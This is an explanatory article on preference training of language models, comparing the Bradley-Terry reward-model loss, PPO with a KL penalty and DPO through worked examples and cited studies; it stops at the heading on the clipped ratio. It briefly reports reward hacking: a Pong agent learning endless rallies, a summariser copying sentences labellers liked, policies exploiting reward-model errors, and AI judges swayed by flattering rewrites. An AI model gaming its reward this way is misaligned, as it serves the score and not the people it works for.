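# Reward-model loss, PPO and direct preference optimisation: how the ways of training language models on preferences compare

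## Learning from comparisons between answers

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A labeller, either a person or another AI system, marks the better of two answers the model has given to the same prompt. Developers then use many thousands of these judgements to train the model towards the preferred kind of answer. There are two main ways to do this. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model.

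The older method began with simulated robots and Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People compared pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on it. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its text. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model learned to copy out whole sentences, which labellers liked, perhaps because copying made a summary quick to check.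 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported better results with about 65,000 comparisons and closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size without preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests from users, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

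*Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced DPO in May 2023 and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and that it took them until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed, along with a great deal of research. Lambert now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback and training.

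### Tokens, probabilities and the reference policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be one token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in the case of Meta's Llama 3. Software draws one token, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in their tutorial. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

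π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Multiplying hundreds of token probabilities gives a number too small to handle comfortably, so in practice people work with logarithms. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for any rule that picks actions.

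Preference training usually starts from a model that has been pretrained and then fine-tuned on demonstrations. Pretraining on a huge body of text teaches the model to predict the next token, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer prompts. For fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers from people or a stronger model, and raise the log-probability of each demonstrated answer. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy that preference training will change, and another stays frozen as the reference policy, π_ref.

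The frozen copy is there to limit drift. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from answers of a certain kind, so its scores become inaccurate when the policy's answers differ too much from those. The policy may also converge on a handful of high-scoring answers and lose its variety. DPO keeps the frozen copy too, and it should resemble the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, as often happens with public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it instead.

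### Why labellers compare

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology and a new date, while the rejected one advises the student to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it. "Chosen" means only "better than the other one". Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a model can still learn from the pair. Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another 73% of the time.

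A labeller could instead give each answer a mark out of ten, but people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when annotators judged aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, one annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme marks ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove this kind of difference, because someone who marks everything a point too high will still put the same answer first. The paper also reports that agreement improved modestly when annotators compared pairs. Each annotator's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave marks. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues noticed the same thing with text.

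In the most direct test, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers in each. In half of the design, workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities. In the other half, they said which of two numbers was larger. The researchers then turned the numerical answers into comparisons and counted errors, or disagreements between workers where no correct answer existed. Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for numerical answers. For advertising taglines, the task closest to judging written answers, the rates were 29% and 31%, so the study gives weaker support to comparisons of text than its overall result suggests. Comparisons can also provide less information, since each yields at most one bit, while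 a mark from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons work better when their noise is low enough, and advise trying both methods on a few items first.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges behave differently from the human labellers discussed so far. The researchers took pairs on which a judge model had already stated a preference and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges that compared the two answers switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases, against 9% for judges that scored each answer alone. The four judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. Still, a good share of preference data now comes from AI judges, and the usual argument for comparisons does not automatically apply to them.

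In practice, the distinction between marks and comparisons is blurred, because marks can be converted into pairs before training, as rankings are. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so reading a prompt once produced 6 to 36 pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets. The best results came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate marks for qualities of each answer, such as helpfulness. The researchers averaged these marks to decide which answer counted as chosen.

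### One prompt, three answers

A small example, with the same numbers throughout, illustrates the remaining definitions and the losses later on. Suppose there is one prompt and the model can give only three answers, A, B and C.

| Answer | Reference probability | Log-probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2 |

The reference policy gives the worst answer half the time, and its average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. "True reward" means the score that drives the labellers' choices. Nobody observes this score, so training can use only the labels.

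Both routes normally use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get from rewards to labels. It turns any number into a probability, giving 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.88 at z = 2. The 1952 Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another is σ of the difference between their rewards. On that assumption, labellers pick C over A 88% of the time, and they pick B over A, or C over B, 73% of the time. About one in eight votes between A and C should therefore go to A, so these votes are not mistakes in the data.

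The other quantity is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], summed over all answers y.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If training swaps the probabilities of A and C, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. B contributes nothing to the divergence, A contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.18 and C contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.46, for a total of about 0.27 nats. Average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.3. A policy that always answers C would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. So the first 0.6 of extra reward adds 0.27 nats of divergence, and the next 0.7 adds another 1.33. Whether the second step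 is worth taking depends on the KL coefficient β, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy.

A real model has far too many possible answers for such sums. Developers estimate the divergence from samples instead.

### Two routes from the same pairs

The two-stage route starts with the fine-tuned model, a set of preference pairs, and a set of prompts without answers or labels. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model and 31,000 bare prompts for PPO. The first stage trains the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer changed to output a single number. In the second stage, the policy writes answers to the bare prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty.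 PPO also trains a value network to predict the score from a partial answer, so that the update can depend on whether the answer turned out better or worse than predicted.

DPO needs the fine-tuned model and the preference pairs. It compares the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers with those of the frozen reference policy, and adjusts the policy directly.

| | Two-stage RLHF with PPO | DPO |
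|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs and bare prompts | Preference pairs |
| Networks in training | Reward model; then policy and value network | Policy |
| Frozen networks during policy training | Reward model and reference policy | Reference policy |
| Answers the policy learns from | Its own, written during training | Those in the dataset |
| Result | A policy and a separate reward model | A policy, which also defines an implicit reward |

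DPO avoids a considerable amount of work, which Ivison and colleagues say includes the reward-model stage, the value network and the slow generation of answers during training. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, the reward model and the value network were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their largest policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

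The reward-model loss and the PPO objective are used in successive stages of one method, and DPO replaces both stages. A developer cannot choose PPO in place of the reward-model loss, because PPO needs a score to maximise. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with an implicit reward, computed from the policy, in place of the reward model's score.

The routes also differ in where the answers come from. Standard DPO is offline training because it uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. PPO is online training because the policy learns from answers it has just written. However, the labels used to train the reward model may be as old as those used in DPO, and some early authors called training "online" only when people kept labelling new answers during it. Fresh labels could matter a lot. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward function only to comparisons from the start of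 training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the summariser trained with fresh labels 71% of the time, but that fresh labels made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that PPO pursues, reward minus a KL penalty, so in theory the two methods lead to the same policy. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers and that the preference model is right. Real networks are less flexible and real datasets are finite, so the methods need to be compared on four points. The first is data, meaning how many preference pairs each method needs and how well those pairs cover the answers that the trained policy might give. The second is stability, meaning how easily training goes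 wrong and how much tuning it takes to prevent that. The third is over-optimisation, which occurs when further training improves the learned objective but makes the answers worse. The fourth is what each method assumes about human preferences, starting with the Bradley-Terry model's premise that one score per answer can account for everybody's choices.

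## The Bradley-Terry loss for training a reward model

A reward model outputs scores, but its training data contain only labellers' choices. The Bradley-Terry model uses the scores to calculate how probable each choice is, so the reward model can be trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Write Δ for the score gap in a preference pair, r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the recorded label had probability σ(Δ). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives something to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

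L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Both ways of writing it are common, as Lambert notes. It is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no prediction, with Δ as the log-odds that the labeller picks the chosen answer.

Zeng and colleagues describe one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. A labeller perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of picking an answer is exactly σ of its reward minus the other answer's reward. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve and a different loss.

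In the example with answers A, B and C, neighbouring answers have a true reward gap of 1, and A and C have a gap of 2. The table shows the loss when a reward model has gaps of these sizes in the right direction (positive) or the wrong one (negative). The last column gives the pair's weight in the gradient.

| Score gap Δ | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
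| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

### How much each pair contributes

The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward model's parameters is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected)].

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A pair whose chosen answer scores 5 higher than the rejected one has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a tied pair. As training proceeds, the pairs that the model already ranks correctly and by a wide margin contribute almost nothing, and most of the gradient comes from the others.

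The votes that remain include mislabelled and minority ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that swapping the two answers in a pair multiplies its gradient by −e^Δ. If C scores 2 higher than A, a vote for A over C therefore has a gradient about 7.4 times as large as a vote for C over A, in the opposite direction. If 2 is the true gap, C also wins about 7.4 times as many votes, so the gradients cancel and the gap settles there. A larger gap would raise the average loss over these votes, from 0.365 at a gap of 2 to 0.603 at a gap of 5.

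The size of an update also depends on the term in brackets, the difference between the gradients of the two scores. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that these gradients nearly cancel if the network represents the two answers in nearly the same way. Two pairs with the same prediction error can then receive very different updates, with the smaller update going to the pair whose answers have more similar representations. That may be the very pair the network needs to learn from.

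### What the loss leaves open

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C give the same loss as 10, 11 and 12. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference answer makes the reward unique. Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, which removes only one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts.

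In principle the free constant is harmless when the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt, but it matters when someone interprets a score in absolute terms. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes switching from the helpfulness score to the safety score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test set this threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The threshold was useful, but the loss doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.15 means the same level of safety for every prompt.

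The loss also does not fix the scale of the scores if the data contain no disagreement. In the example, the minority votes for A stopped the gap between A and C from growing past 2. Real datasets often have only one label per pair. If the network can rank every pair as labelled, doubling all the scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite scores minimise the loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for losses with graded labels, and saw the scores grow in training when they left out a penalty on size. A large network trained for long enough could therefore turn an 88% preference into a near certainty.

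### Turning a language model into a reward model

To build a reward model, developers replace the last layer of a fine-tuned language model with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. The network reads the prompt and one answer, and the head converts the network's internal state at the last token into a score. At each training step, the network scores both answers in a pair, and the loss is calculated from the difference between the two scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that this method discards the head's outputs at earlier tokens, so the score does not show which part of an answer accounts for it.

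The starting model matters because the reward model inherits its knowledge. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model to avoid a mismatch in knowledge that could lead them to favour hallucinations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and that larger ones generally perform better on new data.

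A labeller's ranking of K answers to a prompt yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's developers first shuffled all such pairs into one dataset and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could influence K − 1 separate updates, one for each pair it appeared in. They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once. For Llama 3, annotators sometimes edited the chosen answer to improve it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on the resulting three-way rankings, with the edited answer first and the rejected one last.

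The most common defence against overfitting is to stop training early, usually after one epoch (one pass through the data). Meta did this for Llama 2 after longer training had led to overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same choice for a 72-billion-parameter reward model, after trials of longer schedules. One epoch is not a firm rule, though. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark and trained many reward models, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

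Other remedies change the objective. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes adding a language-modelling loss on the preferred answers, which earlier work found helps reward models transfer to new tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean from the scores, and penalising length during training because longer answers tend to get higher scores. It also suggests separate heads for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, because using a single score forces a trade-off between them. Meta went further with Llama 2 and trained two separate reward models.

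### Labels that record more than a choice

Labellers often say how much better the chosen answer is, for example "slightly" or "significantly". The plain loss ignores this. Afsharrad and colleagues set out three common ways to use it:

| Variant | Loss for one pair | Settings, from strongest to weakest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | −m log σ(Δ) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
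| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

A margin m keeps a pair's gradient weight high until the score gap Δ is larger. The weight becomes 1 − σ(Δ − m), as *APLOT* (2025) shows, so a pair with a gap of 2 and a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.12. Scaling the loss makes strong preferences count for more, but the scores can still grow without limit. Soft labels prevent this because the loss is lowest at a finite gap, log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 0.6 for p = 0.65.

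The choice of weights and margins is largely guesswork. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1 for its version of the scaled loss, a much steeper scale than 3, 2 and 1. *UltraFeedback* (2023) sets the margin from the difference between two ratings and maps it to the range 0 to 1, because datasets with different rating scales made training unstable. Margins may matter less when there is plenty of data. Meta found that margins improved Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different answers, but dropped them for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

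Finer labels have some theoretical support. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the loss to graded labels, including ties, and proves that these labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between grades. If the difference between two responses' scores falls between one pair of thresholds, the grade is "slightly better"; if it falls between the next pair, the grade is "better", and so on. The probability of each grade is a difference between two logistic functions, and training fits the thresholds and the scores together.

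They compared this method with the three in the table, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of the new method assumes that preferences are symmetric, so that "A is much better than B" is as strong as "B is much worse than A". In their published scores, it beat all three older methods in seven of the twelve comparisons. With Llama trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, it reached 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, against 80.2% for the margin loss. With Zephyr on the same data, it reached 76.8%, against 80.7% for soft labels. It therefore seems a reasonable default, though it isn't always the most accurate method.

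The gain in predicting the strength of a preference is clearer. On 448 test pairs, the new method came within one grade of the label 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds afterwards to a reward model trained with an older loss reached 48.7% at best. The new method also cut ranking errors from 433 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss to 282, and the average score gap in those errors from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of the drop in the score gap may come from smaller scores overall, since the method penalises large thresholds and the plain loss has no such penalty.

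If each answer has its own numerical rating, training can use the rating gap directly. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, treat the gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap. With normally distributed noise of variance V, maximum likelihood gives the usual loss plus a squared error:

−log σ(Δ) + (rating gap − Δ)²/(2V).

They developed it for DPO, but the formula starts from an ordinary reward function. Setting V small treats the ratings as reliable and pulls Δ towards them. In theory the benefit could be large, because the known error bounds for methods that use only choices grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and accurate ratings remove this dependence. The example shows why, since further votes reveal little about the size of the gap once C beats A nearly every time.

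### Accuracy and its limits

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Noise in the labels limits this accuracy. Even the true rewards would match only 88% of votes between A and C and 73% of the others. On Meta's helpfulness data, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was right for 80.7% of pairs that labellers had marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Its average of 63.2% therefore depends heavily on the share of close calls in the test set.

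Meta's developers still thought that, other things being equal, a better reward model would lead directly to a better chat model. Later evidence has made this harder to defend, partly because a reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while policy training also depends on how far apart they are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise with a quantity called reward variance. For a given prompt, it is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy:

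Var = Σ π(y|x) (r(x, y) − mean score)², summed over all answers y.

With the true rewards and the reference policy from the example, the mean reward is 0.7 and the variance is 0.61. We can add a fourth answer, D, which is better than C but which the policy gives only once in a million tries. A reward model that scores A, B, C and D at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 2 ranks them all correctly, but the variance of its scores under the policy is only about 0.00007. The policy almost never produces D, and the other answers get nearly equal scores, so the policy gradient is very small.

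Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The result concerns speed early in training. Accuracy still matters, because a policy trained for long on an inaccurate reward model may start to exploit its errors.

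In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and used a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which was perfectly accurate by design but led to slow improvement, and they say that other sets of reward models can show a different relationship. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another.

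Some errors also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score usually does little harm if it lies below the policy's current average reward, because training makes such answers less likely anyway, and that some errors even help. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy gives them 68%, 30% and 2% of the time, so the average reward is 0.34. In the paper's simplest setting, the push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.20 for B and only 0.03 for C, so the policy first moves towards B, the mediocre answer, and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave B a low score would move the policy to C sooner.

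Shang and colleagues then trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. They tried a revised accuracy measure that doesn't count harmless errors. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Benchmarks are much better at predicting how well a reward model works in another use, best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly identified the weakest models, but results levelled off above a score of about 50. Performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt. In those cases,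 some of the top-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all.

A benchmark closer to the task can help. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared two benchmarks. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on a cultural knowledge benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of computing a score. Label accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a measure that also checked the reasons behind each verdict correlated at 0.95. However, the label accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

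The most recent evidence also comes from generative judges, which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* to label new pairs of stories for online DPO. This method applies the DPO loss to answers the policy has just written. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but those that answered at once led to higher peak quality in seven of eight comparisons. Another trained judge scored quality, and because it also answered at once, it may share their biases. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by the judges that answered at once only 42 times.

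Accuracy can still rule out bad reward models. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), untrained judges that agreed with people 43% to 52% of the time made the policy worse than it was at the start. But choosing among decent reward models seems to require testing them with the actual policy and prompts.

### What a separate scorer makes possible

The extra training stage produces a reward model that can score a single answer to any prompt, including prompts for which nobody has compared answers. The developer can also use it for more than one purpose. Meta used Llama 2's reward models both for PPO and for rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the highest-scoring one. Meta trained the smaller chat models on answers that the largest one wrote and the reward model selected. The mismatches that RewardBench 2 found between reward models and unrelated policies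 limit such reuse. The paper advises developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and retrain the model in their own setup.

Developers can also test the reward model before using it to train a policy. One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the score differences among correct answers are smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. If the reward model is biased, developers can correct it at this stage. *Patterning in Practice* does so by reweighting the training pairs and retraining, and where the method calls for a negative weight, it swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

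## Policy-gradient training against a reward model with a KL penalty

Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and train the policy to write answers that score highly. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over answers y that the policy writes. The full objective averages J over a large set of prompts. The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's answers, so the two terms combine into one penalised reward for each answer:

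R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference policy does, the answer's score drops by 2.3β. Answers the policy gives less often than the reference policy receive a bonus.

### The policy that maximises the objective

If the policy could be any distribution over answers, the maximum would have an exact formula. To find it, write the reward r as β log exp(r/β) and merge the logarithms:

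J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log{π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]}, summed over all answers y.

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

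When β = 1 in the example with answers A, B and C, multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by e⁰, e¹ and e² gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their total, 2.79, gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
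| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

With β = 1, a policy that always answers C has an objective of 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the optimum as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward answers. An answer that the reference policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

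The constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined cancels out of this formula. The scale of the scores still matters, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. A β of 0.1 can therefore keep the policy close to the reference model with one reward model and let it move much further away with another.

A real model has too many possible answers for developers to compute Z, so they sample some and use them to estimate which way to move the policy.

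### The policy gradient and its baseline

Both the probabilities and the penalised reward depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) has two parts. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the part that comes from the probabilities into an average over samples. The part that comes from R is −β Σ π ∇log π = −β Σ ∇π, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves

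∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)].

The software can therefore treat R as a fixed number. It samples an answer, computes the change to the model's weights that would make that answer more likely, and applies that change scaled by R. This algorithm is called REINFORCE.

For the same reason, subtracting a baseline b from R leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided b does not depend on the sampled answer. The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the answer was than expected. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter (a logit) for each of A, B and C, and training has just begun. The average gradient for C's parameter is 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26. An estimate from one sampled answer has a standard deviation of 0.68 without a baseline and 0.40 with the average reward, 0.7, as the baseline.

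The difference becomes much larger if the reward model gives scores of 10, 11 and 12, which have the same Bradley-Terry loss as 0, 1 and 2. Without a baseline, training strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, even A, and the standard deviation rises to 4.7. Training would then need about 137 times as many samples to be as precise as it is with a baseline of 10.7.

### One iteration of PPO

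*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO for reinforcement learning in general. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works with language models, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports settings from a successful implementation. PPO treats each token as a separate action. One iteration goes as follows.

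1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token. Xu and colleagues used 512 answers per batch, of up to 256 tokens for dialogue and 1,024 for computer programs.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score.
3. The reference policy computes its own probability for each token. Every token receives a penalty of β times the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the last token also receives the score.
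4. The value network reads each partial answer and predicts the total reward still to come. The software compares these predictions with what followed to estimate an advantage for each token.
5. The software splits the batch into smaller ones, four in this case, and updates the policy and the value network on each in turn. It then discards the answers, and the policy writes new ones.

Suppose a three-token answer has a score of 2, and β is 0.1. The table shows steps 3 and 4 with made-up predictions from the value network.

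| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference policy | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reward after the KL penalty | −0.05 | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Predicted total before the token | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One-step surprise δ | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.94 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The surprise δ is the token's own reward plus the change in the predicted total. The prediction fell from 1.5 to 1.0 after token 2, so that token's surprise is −0.49. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, calculates a token's advantage by adding up the surprises from that token onwards, multiplying each later one by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, token 2's advantage is just its own surprise, and the token becomes less likely only because the value network's prediction fell. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is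 the reward that actually followed minus the prediction before the token. A low λ reduces noise but passes on any mistakes in the value network.

### The clipped ratio

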